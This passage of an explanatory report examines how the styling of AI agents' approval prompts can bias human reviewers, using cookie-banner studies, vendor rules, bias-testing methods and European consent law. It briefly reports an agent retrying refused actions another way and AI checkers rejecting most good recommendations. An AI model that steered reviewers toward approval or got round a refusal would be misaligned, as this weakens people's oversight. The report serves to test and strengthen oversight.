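Agents can also encounter dark patterns on the websites they use. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites with one dark pattern each and recruited 22 people. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight by watching a recording. The researchers counted letting the video play as approval and skipping ahead as refusal.

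For ten of the 16 patterns, people avoided the manipulation more often when supervising an agent than when acting alone. They avoided it equally often for four and less often for two. (The paper's text counts the four ties as improvements.) The biggest gain was for harmful preselected settings, which 33.3% of people avoided when alone and 80.0% avoided when supervising. But each percentage is based on only about 11 people, so one person's choice changes it by roughly nine points.

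Operator itself may account for much of the avoidance. When Tang and colleagues tested it without a supervisor, it got past 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervisors did worst on those five, with avoidance rates from 25% to 82%. These patterns are also the most similar to an approval prompt, because the outcome depended on what the person did when the agent needed an answer. Supervisors still avoided four of the five more often than people working alone did.

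Supervising the agent also narrowed people's attention. Participants tended to watch whatever the agent had selected and ignore the rest of the page, and they reported noticing fewer dark patterns than when they worked alone. They often avoided a dark pattern without recognising it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. An approval prompt could narrow attention in the same way, since it shows the email the agent proposes to send but none of the alternatives.

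In a result similar to those of the cookie experiments, 90.9% of people working alone resisted a layout that made one option stand out, but only 33.3% changed a harmful preselected setting. Each figure comes from a single website, so the comparison is only suggestive. The researchers changed the websites but not the request for approval.

### The missing experiment

Searches of recent research preprints turn up no experiment that randomises the colour, prominence or default of an agent's approve button. The closest studies varied other things, such as how users are warned about the agent. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a 303-participant study of deceptive agents, compared warnings shown as a one-time notice, a small permanent icon and a dialog that interrupts the user. Companies could easily test button styling on their own users, and some may have done so without publishing the results.

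So no study has tested the central inference, that styling which changes people's answers to cookie banners and security warnings would also change how many harmful requests they approve from an agent. Each main finding from those settings leaves a specific question open.

| Finding in another setting | Open question for an agent's prompt |
|---|---|
| Greying out the other answers barely changed acceptance of cookies | Does a bright "Allow" beside a grey "Cancel" raise approval of harmful requests? |
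| Hiding "reject all" cut refusals of cookies by about two-thirds or more | Would people who want to stop a particular action also give up if "Cancel" were in a menu? |
| Preselecting "reject" in an access review made people refuse more, but no more accurately | Would preselecting "Cancel" stop harmful requests without blocking as many useful ones? |
| Chrome's redesigned warning made many more people turn back | Would a similar design still work on someone who sees hundreds of prompts a week? |

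There are good reasons to expect styling to affect approval of agents' actions differently from consent to cookies. People who review an agent's work have usually asked for that work, so approving gets them something they want, whereas few people visit a website to accept its cookies. High approval rates and trust in an employer's software could also change how people respond to styling.

The styling of existing prompts may affect approval, even though evidence is lacking. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands with one prompt design, but without a comparison to other designs, nobody can tell how much of that was due to the design.

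## What happens when a deployer restyles an agent's prompt?

Several organisations shape the prompt that Ruth sees. The company that trained the model decides which actions to flag as risky. The makers of the agent framework, the ready-made code that connects the model to its tools, influence whether a flag pauses the agent. The deployer usually builds the screen. The first two give the deployer rules, mostly about when to ask and what to explain, but let the deployer choose the colour, size and position.

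### Who decides what the reviewer sees

A model developer controls the whole approval prompt only in its own products. For example, OpenAI designed both the model and the screen for its browsing agent, and the *Operator system card* lists confirmation prompts before critical actions among the agent's safeguards. Another company that builds an agent on the same kind of model has to supply its own screen.

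Google's computer-use tool for developers lets a model operate a browser or desktop by looking at screenshots and choosing clicks and keystrokes. A safety system can mark a proposed action as allowed, blocked or needing confirmation. If the action needs confirmation, the deployer's application must ask the end user before going ahead. The application then sends Google a value meaning that the user agreed, but this value contains no information about what the user saw.

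Google's sample code for this step prints a message that the action needs confirmation, then returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. This is obviously a placeholder, but a developer who copied it unchanged would have an agent that announces each risky action and then takes it without approval. Deployers can also ask to switch off some of the categories that trigger confirmation, such as changes to files, although the model may still request confirmation in some cases.

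OpenAI gives developers more detailed rules about when to ask. The application should ask immediately before the agent sends a message, deletes data or confirms a payment. The agent can upload a file if the user explicitly told it to at the start of the task, but the user must take over for the last step of changing a password. Each confirmation should explain the action, the risk and how the agent will use the data. OpenAI expects the application to enforce these rules, since instructions to the model can't replace such controls. In its sample code, a script runs only if the person types "yes", so pressing Enter alone counts as a refusal, which is the opposite of the default in the other company's sample.

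The Model Context Protocol is looser. *Tools* (2026), from the protocol's July 2026 version, recommends that applications ask for confirmation and show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. Both recommendations are marked SHOULD, which means developers may depart from them with good reason. A stricter rule, marked MUST, requires applications to distrust a tool's own labels about its behaviour unless they come from a trusted server, so a deployer shouldn't print "read-only" in a prompt just because an unknown supplier says so.

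| | Google | OpenAI | Model Context Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking first | Required when the safety system flags an action | Required for listed actions | Recommended |
| What to show | Sample code prints the safety system's explanation | The action, the risk and the use of data | Recommended: the tool's inputs |
| Colour, size, position and default | Left to the deployer | Left to the deployer | Left to the deployer |

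The deployer also largely decides what happens after a user refuses an action. The application might send the model feedback or end the interaction, according to Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool*. OpenAI tells developers not to run the refused action and to let the model know what did and didn't happen. If the application doesn't let the model know, the agent may try the same thing another way.

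Frameworks and starter code have their own defaults. The starter program in Steel's *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use* acknowledges OpenAI's safety checks automatically, though Steel tells developers to change this setting in production and show the checks to a person. OpenAI's own starter example stops when a check appears. Settings can also fail. In January 2026, Agno's *Enforce human approval for MCP tool calls* announced that the framework's confirmation setting now applied correctly to MCP tools. Before the fix, a deployer could presumably have switched confirmation on and not received it for those tools.

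### Why tuning for finished tasks favours approval

A deployer can unintentionally end up with a prompt that makes approval more likely. OpenAI suggests comparing designs for an agent's tools on task success, time to completion, number of model turns, recovery from unexpected screens and adherence to permission rules. These measures suit tools, but a team that uses task success and time to completion to choose between approval prompts will tend to pick the one that gets fewer refusals and faster answers.

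Suppose the boiler firm tries a new prompt on 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful. With the old prompt, Ruth approves 968 harmless requests and two harmful ones, so the agent completes 970 actions. With the new one, she approves all 1,000. The team's dashboard shows 30 more completed actions and less time spent waiting. Eighteen of those 30 actions are harmful, but the dashboard doesn't distinguish them from the other 12.

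Cost gives deployers the same incentive. When Google added computer use to one of its cheaper models, The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* noted that any saving would depend partly on how often the safety checks interrupted the agent to ask for confirmation.

Cookie banners are an imperfect comparison because a website usually gains when visitors accept, whereas the boiler firm loses money if a refund goes to the wrong customer, so it has a good reason to want Ruth to refuse such refunds. A software company that sells agents to other businesses is probably more tempted to style prompts in ways that encourage approval, since its customers pay for the bad refunds while slow, unfinished tasks make its product look worse. Even the boiler firm may be tempted, because it will notice delays every day and a wrong refund perhaps once a year.

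One remedy is to also track how long people spend on each approval. Agentic AI Wiki's *Approval & Confirmation UX*, a design guide, recommends protecting this time while reducing the number of approvals per completed task. Tracking it would expose a prompt that reviewers answer in under a second, although someone who left the prompt open while away would look like a careful reader.

### Designs that deployers inherit

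Many deployers will not design a prompt at all. They will use a supplier's component or ask a language model to write one.

Cookie banners offer a precedent. Many websites get theirs from services run by *consent-management firms*. Toth, Bielova and Roca (2022), in *On dark patterns and manipulation of website publishers by CMPs*, installed ten such services from five firms on empty websites with their default settings. Six of the ten banners made "Accept" stand out more than "Reject", and a seventh had no "Reject" button on its first page. Another gave the two buttons the same font, colour and size on its first page, but put "Allow All" at the top of its second page and "Reject All" at the bottom.

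Toth and colleagues think these firms have a conflict of interest because they help websites both obey privacy law and earn money from advertising. One firm, CookiePro, advertised that it could "maximize opt-in" and offered a tool for comparing the consent rates of two banners. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) calls the business "manipulation-as-a-service".

The experiment with empty websites shows which presets the firms supplied, but not how many customers kept them. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026) examined about 14,000 live sites and found that banners from two firms, Didomi and OneTrust, were more likely to have highlighted accept buttons, especially in Europe and among globally popular sites. This could be because customers kept the presets, or because websites that want more consent choose those firms. Either way, the most common bias in the presets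 was emphasis, which seems to change cookie choices much less than a missing "Reject" button does.

Language models can introduce similar designs without being asked. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) had four models write code for 15 parts of an online shop, such as a search panel and a form for cancelling a membership. People trained in interaction design checked all 1,080 results. When the instructions didn't mention anyone's interests, 52.5% of the results contained at least one design that the checkers judged deceptive. With instructions to maximise measures such as sales and conversion rates, the share rose to 68.3%. With instructions about usability, the share was 46.7%, which was not clearly different from 52.5%.

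These figures count designs that experts labelled deceptive, whether or not they misled anyone. The experts also read the models' explanations of their designs, so a bright red button could count if the model had written that red creates urgency. About a fifth of the instances they found used colour this way, which may have had little effect on real shoppers.

No one seems to have run the same check on approval prompts, and we can't predict the outcome from the shop results. Deceptive designs appeared in every banner advertising a deal and in 81.9% of the cancellation forms, but in only 5.6% of the search panels. An approval prompt offers a choice that the business may care about, like a cancellation form, but it is also a plain working tool, like a search panel. The models tested, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also well behind current ones.

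Asking a model for a fair design may not be enough to get one. In a second, smaller test, Chen and colleagues told two of the models to avoid deceptive or manipulative designs, and 48.6% of the results still contained one, compared with 54.2% without the instruction. When they gave the models a list of human values, such as autonomy and informed consent, the figure was 38.9%, but differences of this size could have arisen by chance (p = 0.21). A deployer whose developers ask a model for "an approval box that maximises completed tasks" should check the result closely for deceptive or manipulative design.

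### Published advice points both ways

Developers will find conflicting guidance on how to style approval prompts. AgentInterface's *How to design an agent approval flow users actually understand* recommends making "approve" more visually prominent than "reject" when the agent is confident about an action, and giving the buttons equal weight when the case is ambiguous. Agentic AI Wiki recommends always making the safe, reversible option the default, even though this adds a click in the usual case, and warns against putting a destructive action where a habitual press of Enter would trigger it.

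A deployer could technically follow both guides by making the "Approve" button bright and setting the keyboard default to "Refuse". But AgentInterface's advice is meant to convey the agent's confidence to a reviewer who is reading the prompt, while Agentic AI Wiki's is meant for a reviewer who has stopped reading.

The second assumption is safer, given how many testers approved Anthropic's dangerous command. The agent's confidence is also a poor basis for emphasis, because the reviewer is there to catch the agent's mistakes, including confident ones. An agent that has picked the wrong Martin Hale from the customer list may be completely confident, and Ruth would then see the brighter "Approve" button on a request she should refuse.

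AgentInterface also recommends yellow prompts, to signal that something needs attention without causing alarm. In Google's test of browser warnings, yellow did worse than grey. AgentInterface also says people should understand a prompt within three seconds, which suits a simple email but not a request that depends on what the agent did five steps earlier. Neither guide reports an experiment on its recommendations. AgentInterface is also preparing a ready-made component that applies its advice, so deployers who never read the guide could end up with prompts that favor the approve button.

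### One refund prompt, restyled five times

Suppose the boiler firm has cancelled Martin Hale's annual service and Ruth asks the agent to deal with it. The agent asks for approval to send him an apology and refund £180. The original prompt has two identical buttons, "Approve" and "Refuse". It shows the full email address, the message and the account that will receive the money. Pressing Enter does nothing, and the "Always allow" box is unticked.

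OpenAI lets developers group risky actions in one prompt if the actions are imminent and well defined. Grouping the apology and the refund makes a small difference even before the restyling, because it saves Ruth a click but prevents her from approving the apology while refusing the refund. The firm's software team then makes five changes to the prompt.

First, the deployer turns "Approve" green and leaves "Refuse" grey. The cookie experiments give fairly strong evidence that colour alone barely increases how often people give an answer they already usually give. Applying this to refunds is a reasonable extrapolation. But Ruth refuses only about 30 requests in 1,000, so even a one-point rise in approvals would remove a third of her refusals. No experiment shows whether the lost refusals would be the important ones.

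Next, the team replaces the "Refuse" button with a text link. Ruth will predictably refuse less often, but it's hard to say how much less. In the German cookie study, about 22% fewer people clicked "Accept" when it was a link than when it was a button, but they had no other answer to choose. If Ruth's refusals fell by the same proportion, they would drop from 30 to about 23. The much larger effects, like the one Nouwens and colleagues measured, came from removing the refusal option from the first page. A visible link is a milder change, though a faint link in small type is closer to removing the option.

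Third, pressing Enter now approves the request. No study in the earlier sections tested a keyboard shortcut by itself, so this judgement rests mostly on reasoning. In the access review, preselecting "accept" made people faster without detectably changing their decisions, which is mildly reassuring. But if Ruth is typing to a colleague when the box appears, the Enter meant for her message would send £180. Evidence about how people decide is of little use for estimating how often such accidents would happen. The Cloudscape Design System puts the keyboard focus on the heading of such a request instead of on the approve button, which has almost no downside.

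Fourth, the team folds the address, message and account into a closed panel. This is the only change with evidence from agents' own prompts. In Hossain and colleagues' test, approval of harmful requests was about 12 points lower when people could see the exact details as well as a short description. But the study was small, and it compared showing the details with leaving them out, so it didn't test a closed panel. Folded details are the same as missing ones for reviewers who never open the panel, so a similar rise in approval of harmful requests is a plausible guess for them. That guess is too high for reviewers who do open it.

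A prompt can collapse some details and still show the important ones. Cloudscape puts technical parameters in an expandable section to keep the box compact, but its example of a request to update live software keeps the service, version and location visible. The equivalent details here are the full address, the amount and the receiving account.

Finally, the team ticks "Always allow" in advance. Pre-ticked boxes had a very large effect in the German study, although part of it probably came from the effort of ticking several boxes by hand. Ruth would need only one click to clear the box, so the effect on each prompt could be much smaller. The change would almost certainly still lead her to grant more permission, because clicking "Approve" now also allows future actions unless she notices the tick.

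Even a small effect on each prompt would cause trouble. If Ruth clears the box 95% of the time and the prompts are independent, the chance that she misses it at least once in 20 refunds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. After one miss, the agent stops asking about refunds. Wang and colleagues point out that no current product has a principled way to narrow such permissions afterward.

This change is also the one that most clearly conflicts with the developers' rules. OpenAI wants the application to ask immediately before each payment, which a standing permission prevents. Under the Cloudscape guidance, prompts for a single consequential action don't offer a choice of how long the permission lasts, so they wouldn't include the box.

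I would undo the fifth change first, then the fourth, then remove the Enter shortcut, and deal with the green button last. I ranked them by my judgement of likely harm, because the evidence for the different changes comes from different people making different decisions. Nobody has tested all five together. The Enter shortcut could combine badly with the fourth and fifth changes, because one stray press of Enter would approve a refund whose details Ruth hasn't seen and give the agent permission to make more.

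### Good reasons to restyle a prompt

Deployers often have to restyle a prompt for reasons other than steering the user's choice. Two identical grey buttons are easy to confuse, and pale text is hard for people with poor eyesight to read. Someone who can't use a mouse needs to reach every answer from the keyboard. Under Cloudscape's guidelines, all content must be accessible by keyboard, and the outcome of a request should be stated in words as well as colour. Neither rule requires making "Approve" more prominent. The deployer can darken both labels and let people move to either button with the Tab key before pressing Enter.

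Translation can change a prompt's meaning and layout. The translated word for "Cancel" might suggest abandoning the whole job, which could discourage people from refusing one email. Longer labels may no longer fit side by side. Designers usually mirror the layout for Arabic or Hebrew, so a bilingual reviewer who clicks by habit may choose the wrong answer after switching languages. Cloudscape tells writers to avoid directions such as "above" and "below", and to write "choose" instead of "click", so that instructions still make sense when the layout or device changes.

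On a phone, a long email won't fit on the screen next to a log of the agent's earlier steps, so the designer has to collapse part of the content. The buttons may also have to sit one above the other. If "Refuse" is the lower one and slips off the bottom of the screen, the layout hides an answer, even if nobody meant to manipulate the user. Hiding an answer was among the most powerful changes in the cookie experiments. Keeping both buttons at the bottom edge of the screen while the message scrolls above them avoids this problem.

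## How can a prompt be tested for bias?

To test a prompt for bias, a deployer has to examine it and watch how people answer it, because a layout can bias a prompt even if its designers didn't intend it to. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists and experiments as ways to test human oversight of AI in general. A checklist takes fewer resources, but a system can pass it even if the people overseeing it catch nothing. An experiment can show whether oversight works, but the results may not apply to another workplace. They suggest adding experiments when a checklist doesn't settle the question, which is a sensible order for approval prompts too.

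### Inspecting the design

To compare the effort each answer takes, the tester opens the prompt, chooses "Approve" and counts every click, keystroke and scroll until the software records the decision, then does the same for "Refuse". They repeat this on a phone and with the keyboard alone. They also press Enter, press Escape, close the box and leave the prompt unanswered, checking the log each time to see whether the agent acted. Then they measure the size of each button and its contrast with the background. At the boiler firm, these checks would probably take less than an hour and expose all five changes to the refund prompt.

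Automated tools have been better at detecting colour differences between buttons than at finding a way to refuse. *Cookiescanner* (Gundelach and Herrmann, 2023) describes a program that finds cookie banners, clicks their buttons and compares screenshots. In a sample of 1,000 popular websites, it detected 249 of the 329 banners with differently coloured buttons (76%), but only 93 of the 246 with a way to decline or close (38%). The method relied on pages looking identical after accepting and declining, but adverts and pop-ups changed the pages between clicks. It wouldn't work on an approval prompt, because approving and refusing should lead to different results. A deployer can read its own code and logs instead.

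To compare how much two buttons stand out, a tester can use *salient-object detection*, software that predicts which parts of a picture will draw the eye. In *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues applied it to cookie banners. Their model, DeepRare, gives high scores to unusual parts of an image. An image-recognition network first picks out simple features of a screenshot, such as colours, and more complex ones. For each feature, DeepRare groups the pixels by value. If a group contains a share *p* of the pixels, each pixel in it gets a rarity score of −log *p*, so a value found in 1% of pixels scores 4.6 and one found in half scores 0.7. DeepRare then combines the features into a single score for each pixel.

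The researchers averaged the results over 32 slightly altered copies of each screenshot to reduce noise, and scored each button using the average and maximum values of its pixels. They flagged a banner if "accept" scored at least 7% higher than the other buttons. This test flagged 38.0% of 894 banners that otherwise complied with European guidance, while an older method based only on contrast flagged 27.0% of them.

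Grossman and colleagues conclude that earlier work undercounted manipulative designs. That may be right, but they didn't compare the scores with where people look, so the method's accuracy on these banners is unknown, and some of the extra flags could be false alarms. They also borrowed the 7% threshold from other visual tasks, such as judging the size of objects. A 9% threshold would have missed a banner with an obviously highlighted "accept" button, which scored only 8.6% higher. With no threshold, the method would have flagged a 0.15% difference between two identically formatted buttons.

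Measuring a prompt's size and colours directly might work nearly as well as this method. Brightness and contrast, together with differences between websites, explained 77% of the variation in the scores. Adding size, position and format raised this only to 83.5%. The score also depends on the whole screenshot, so the same approval prompt could score differently over a white page and a dark one. Testers should therefore take screenshots in the real program, in both light and dark mode.

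The cookie experiments suggest that an inspector should worry more about a missing "Refuse" option than about a highlighted "Approve" button. The inspector should also check whether the refusal is shown as a link. Gundelach and Herrmann cite a 2022 experiment by Berens and colleagues that found a strong effect from turning the decline button into a link but, like the British cookie study, no effect from highlighting.

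### The mirror test

A deployer can check whether styling changes people's answers by running a *mirror test*, which randomly splits reviewers into two equal groups. One group sees "Approve" in bright blue and "Refuse" in grey, and the other sees the styles swapped. The wording, button positions and evidence stay the same. The styling favours approval in one group and refusal in the other, so half the difference between their approval rates estimates how much the styling shifts approval.

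Suppose, using invented numbers, that each half answers 1,000 requests, and the approval rates are 94% with a blue "Approve" and 88% with a blue "Refuse". The difference is six percentage points, so the estimated pull is half that, or three points. If the decisions were independent, the 95% range would run from about 1.8 to 4.2 points.

The mirror test needs fewer decisions than a comparison with a neutral prompt. The gap between the groups is twice the pull, and detecting a gap twice as large takes about a quarter as many decisions per group. The deployer can also use everyday requests, because it doesn't need to know which ones were harmful.

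However, halving the difference assumes that highlighting either button changes the approval rate by the same amount, which the cookie experiments give some reason to doubt. Suppose a third group saw two identical buttons and approved 93%. The blue "Approve" would then have raised the approval rate by one point and the blue "Refuse" would have lowered it by five, so the estimate of three would be wrong for both. A deployer that plans to use only the blue "Approve" should include the third group.

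If "Approve" is normally green and "Refuse" red, a test that swaps the colours will partly measure confusion, because some people will misread a red "Approve". Switching between versions could also cause misclicks, so each reviewer should keep the same version throughout.

The same method works for preselected answers and keyboard shortcuts, but a deployer shouldn't test those on real refunds. The method also can't show whether a three-point increase in approvals does any harm, because the extra approvals might all be for ordinary emails that reviewers should have approved anyway.

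### Planting requests with known answers

To measure mistakes, the tester needs requests with known right answers. Anthropic created them by changing the command shown on the screen without changing the real one, and the boiler firm could do something similar. Ruth would see a request to send Mr Hale's quote to a stranger, and the software would send nothing whichever button she pressed.

A planted request has to look real and contain the clue a careful reviewer would need to spot the mistake. Before using one, the firm should show it as plain text to two people with plenty of time, and drop it if they disagree about the right answer. The planted requests should cover several kinds of mistake, such as a wrong recipient, a wrong amount and an extra attachment, because a design that helps reviewers catch one kind may not help with another. The firm also needs legitimate requests with known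 answers, which it can take from past tasks where the person who gave the instruction confirmed that the action was right. It then randomly assigns reviewers to the designs and calculates the percentages of unsafe and legitimate requests approved under each.

A test that leaves out legitimate requests can miss the whole effect of a design. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked five AI models to check restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. They varied how much the recommending assistant appeared to have checked its own work. The models rejected 99% to 100% of the bad recommendations however much checking the assistant appeared to have done. But as the account of that checking grew more detailed, the most affected model went from rejecting 58% of the good recommendations to rejecting 96%. The two leading commercial models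 in the test barely changed. A test with only bad recommendations would have found almost no effect. The same applies to tests of automated checks on an agent's actions, which a deployer can run without recruiting anyone.

### Separating judgement from caution

If a new design lowers the unsafe approval rate, reviewers may have become better at spotting harmful requests, or they may just be refusing more requests. *Signal detection theory* separates these two changes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas.

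The theory assumes that each request makes Ruth more or less suspicious, and that she refuses when her suspicion passes a threshold. Harmful requests make her more suspicious on average, but some look innocent, and some legitimate ones look odd. Her *sensitivity*, *d′*, is the distance between her average suspicion of harmful requests and her average suspicion of legitimate ones, measured in standard deviations. Her *caution*, *c*, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. If *H* is the share of harmful requests she refuses and *F* is the share of legitimate requests she refuses, then:

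*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. In Excel it is called NORMSINV. A *d′* of 0 means that the reviewer can't tell harmful requests from legitimate ones. A positive *c* means that the reviewer leans towards approving, so a lower value means more caution.

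Ruth and her colleague Colin both approved 97% of the boiler firm's 1,000 requests, but Ruth's *d′* is about 3.5 and Colin's is about 0.2. The same calculation for Hossain and colleagues' four prompts gives:

| Prompt | Harmful requests refused (*H*) | Legitimate requests refused (*F*) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Plus exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
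| Plus user's instructions and log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Same facts, reorganised | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

From the first prompt to the last, people got better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones and also became more inclined to refuse. If only their caution had changed, they would have approved about 33% of harmful requests and 79% of legitimate ones. If only their ability to tell them apart had changed, they would have approved about 45% and 95%. They actually approved 24% and 86%, so both changes reduced unsafe approvals, and the better judgement offset much of the drop in legitimate approvals that the extra caution would have caused on its own.

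By contrast, preselecting "reject" in the German access review lowered *c* from about 0.3 to 0.1 without raising *d′*, which went from about 2.0 to 1.8.

An interface can also change how cautious people are without noticeably changing their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a set of words contained a particular theme. Some had help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. People who saw its recommendations needed less evidence to say that the theme was present, and their *c* was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people without AI. Neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups.

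Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because people who knew more about the task didn't have a different *c*. That conclusion seems too strong. Their participants were members of the public, and they report whether knowledge predicted *c*, not whether it weakened the effect of the interface.

The values for the four prompts are approximate because they pool everyone's answers. Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling only people with similar sensitivity and caution. Suppose two reviewers both have a *d′* of 2, but one approves readily (*c* = 1) and the other refuses readily (*c* = −1). Pooling their answers gives a *d′* of only about 1.3. A design that made reviewers more alike in their caution could therefore raise the pooled *d′* without improving anyone's judgement.

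Calculating *d′* separately for each person fails when someone refuses no legitimate requests, because *z*(*F*) is then infinite. This probably applies to many of Hossain and colleagues' participants, who each saw only six legitimate requests. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests before calculating each share. In simulations by Hautus, this method approached the true *d′* faster than the main alternative, but under some conditions a substantial error remained even with 400 trials.

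The theory also assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for harmful and legitimate requests. Researchers can test this assumption by asking reviewers how sure they are, but not from yes-or-no answers alone.

Even if we treat every decision as independent, the 95% range for the rise in *d′* from the first prompt to the last is about −0.02 to 1.06. The fall in *c* is more certain, at about 0.30 to 0.84. So the evidence that the richest prompt made people more cautious is stronger than the evidence that it improved their judgement.

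### How many decisions a test needs

A small test will often miss a real bias. For two equal groups, the number of decisions per group that gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, is about:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

| Change in approval rate | Decisions needed per design |
|---|---|
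| 55% to 45% | about 390 |
| 50% to 48% | nearly 10,000 |
| 97% to 98% | about 3,800 |

Hossain and colleagues had 120 decisions on harmful requests for each prompt, enough to reliably detect a fall from 55% to about 37% but not a much smaller one. The last row of the table is more encouraging for a deployer, because a busy company could quickly collect 3,800 everyday decisions per design.

These numbers apply only if each decision comes from a different person. Answers from the same person resemble each other. *Methods for calculating sensitivity and specificity of clustered data* (2012) explains the same problem in medical research that takes several measurements from each patient. The standard adjustment is to multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of decisions per person and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's decisions.

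Suppose *ρ* is 0.2 and each reviewer answers six harmful requests. Each design then needs 780 decisions instead of 390, which takes 130 reviewers. Giving each reviewer 60 harmful requests only reduces that to about 83 reviewers. The boiler firm can't make up for having too few reviewers by testing Ruth for longer. A supplier whose component is used by hundreds of companies is much better placed to run the test, whether or not the law requires it.

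### Rare harms and reviewers who expect a test

Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were harmful, whereas a real reviewer might see one harmful request in 50 or in 1,000. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, early studies found that rarity mainly makes people less willing to report a target, so they catch fewer real ones but also raise fewer false alarms.

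Even trained people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that this affects radiologists and airport security officers. Reviewing approval prompts is a different task, but most of the actions reviewers see are also harmless. A test in which half the actions are harmful therefore probably gives a lower unsafe approval rate than daily work would.

Planting harmful requests at a realistic rate makes the test much longer. If 2% of requests are harmful, collecting 390 decisions on harmful ones takes 19,500 requests per design. Planting them more often is quicker but may change how people behave. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group to improve the detection of rare targets. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had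 done, and it also increased false alarms. Reviewers could therefore be stricter during a test with many harmful requests than they are afterwards.

Reviewers who know that a test is under way may be more careful. The firm could tell staff that planted requests will appear from time to time, without saying when, and then check whether refusals of ordinary requests rise afterward. If reviewers of both designs get the same notice, the comparison is still fair, but it may understate the styling's effect because alert reviewers may rely less on styling.

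Suspicion is least likely to affect a reviewer's answer to the first planted request, since anyone who recognises that request may start looking for the next one. A test using only those first answers would need about 390 reviewers per design to detect a fall from 55% to 45%.

Repeated tests could make a prompt less safe. If Ruth starts to assume that every strange request is a test, she may approve a real one because she thinks nothing will happen. The firm can reduce that risk by telling her after each planted request that it was a test, but this will also remind her to pay attention, which could change her later answers.

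## What do current laws demand of consent and approval prompts?

Privacy laws regulate consent banners in some detail, but no EU law or US federal law specifies how an AI agent's approval prompt should look. Some of the rules for banners also apply to agents' prompts, and the rest show how closely lawmakers have been willing to regulate buttons.

### How neutral a European banner must be

Two European laws govern cookie banners. The ePrivacy Directive requires a website to get consent before it stores cookies it doesn't strictly need. Article 4 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines consent as freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Article 7 requires the company to be able to prove that it got consent, and to make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. Neither law mentions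 the colour or size of a button, or explicitly requires a button for refusing.

The firmest rule bans pre-ticked consent boxes, which had the largest effect of any technique in the cookie experiments. The company Planet49 ran an online lottery whose entry page included a pre-ticked box accepting cookies. In October 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that leaving such a box ticked isn't valid consent, because nobody can tell whether the person agreed or even noticed the box.

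The law is less definite about other techniques. After the campaign group None Of Your Business complained about many websites' cookie banners, national privacy authorities formed a taskforce to agree on how to handle the complaints. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates these authorities, published the taskforce's conclusions in its *Report of the work undertaken by the Cookie Banner Taskforce* (2023). The report describes them as a minimum threshold, so a banner that meets them could still break a stricter national rule.

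| Feature of the banner | What the authorities concluded |
|---|---|
| A consent button with no way to refuse beside it | A "vast majority" thought this illegal; a few disagreed because the Directive doesn't mention a reject option |
| Boxes ticked in advance | No valid consent |
| Refusal offered only as a link | No valid consent if the link is buried in a paragraph or placed outside the banner, with nothing to draw attention to it |
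| Colour and contrast | No general standard; authorities must judge each banner separately |
| Withdrawing consent later | Must be easy to find, but authorities can't insist on a particular icon |

When an authority assesses a banner's colours, it has to ask whether the banner is obviously misleading and gets people to consent unintentionally. The report gives only one example of a contrast that could be obviously misleading, a refuse button whose text is unreadable to almost everyone. A bright blue "Accept" beside a legible grey "Refuse" isn't automatically illegal, although an authority could still object to it.

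The taskforce was strictest about pre-ticked boxes and missing reject buttons, which had the largest effects in experiments, and most lenient about colour. This match with the experiments may be partly luck, as the taskforce's report doesn't cite any.

### French rules and fines

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, says in its *Recommandation proposant des modalités pratiques de mise en conformité* (2026) that a site *must* make refusing as simple as accepting. Beyond that requirement, it *strongly recommends* putting both answers on the same screen. It only *recommends* buttons and text that are the same size, equally easy to read and equally highlighted.

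The same document treats anything short of a positive act of consent as a refusal, including closing the banner or ignoring it. If people can refuse by closing the banner, it must include a notice to that effect. Such a notice might have helped many of the Americans in the browsing experiment.

French courts haven't insisted on identical buttons either. Musset (2026), in *Vie privée sur Internet*, reports that the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld a model banner that the CNIL proposed in 2020. The CNIL recommends equal emphasis, but an association had argued that its model, which has a large "accept all" button at the bottom right, pushed people towards accepting tracking.

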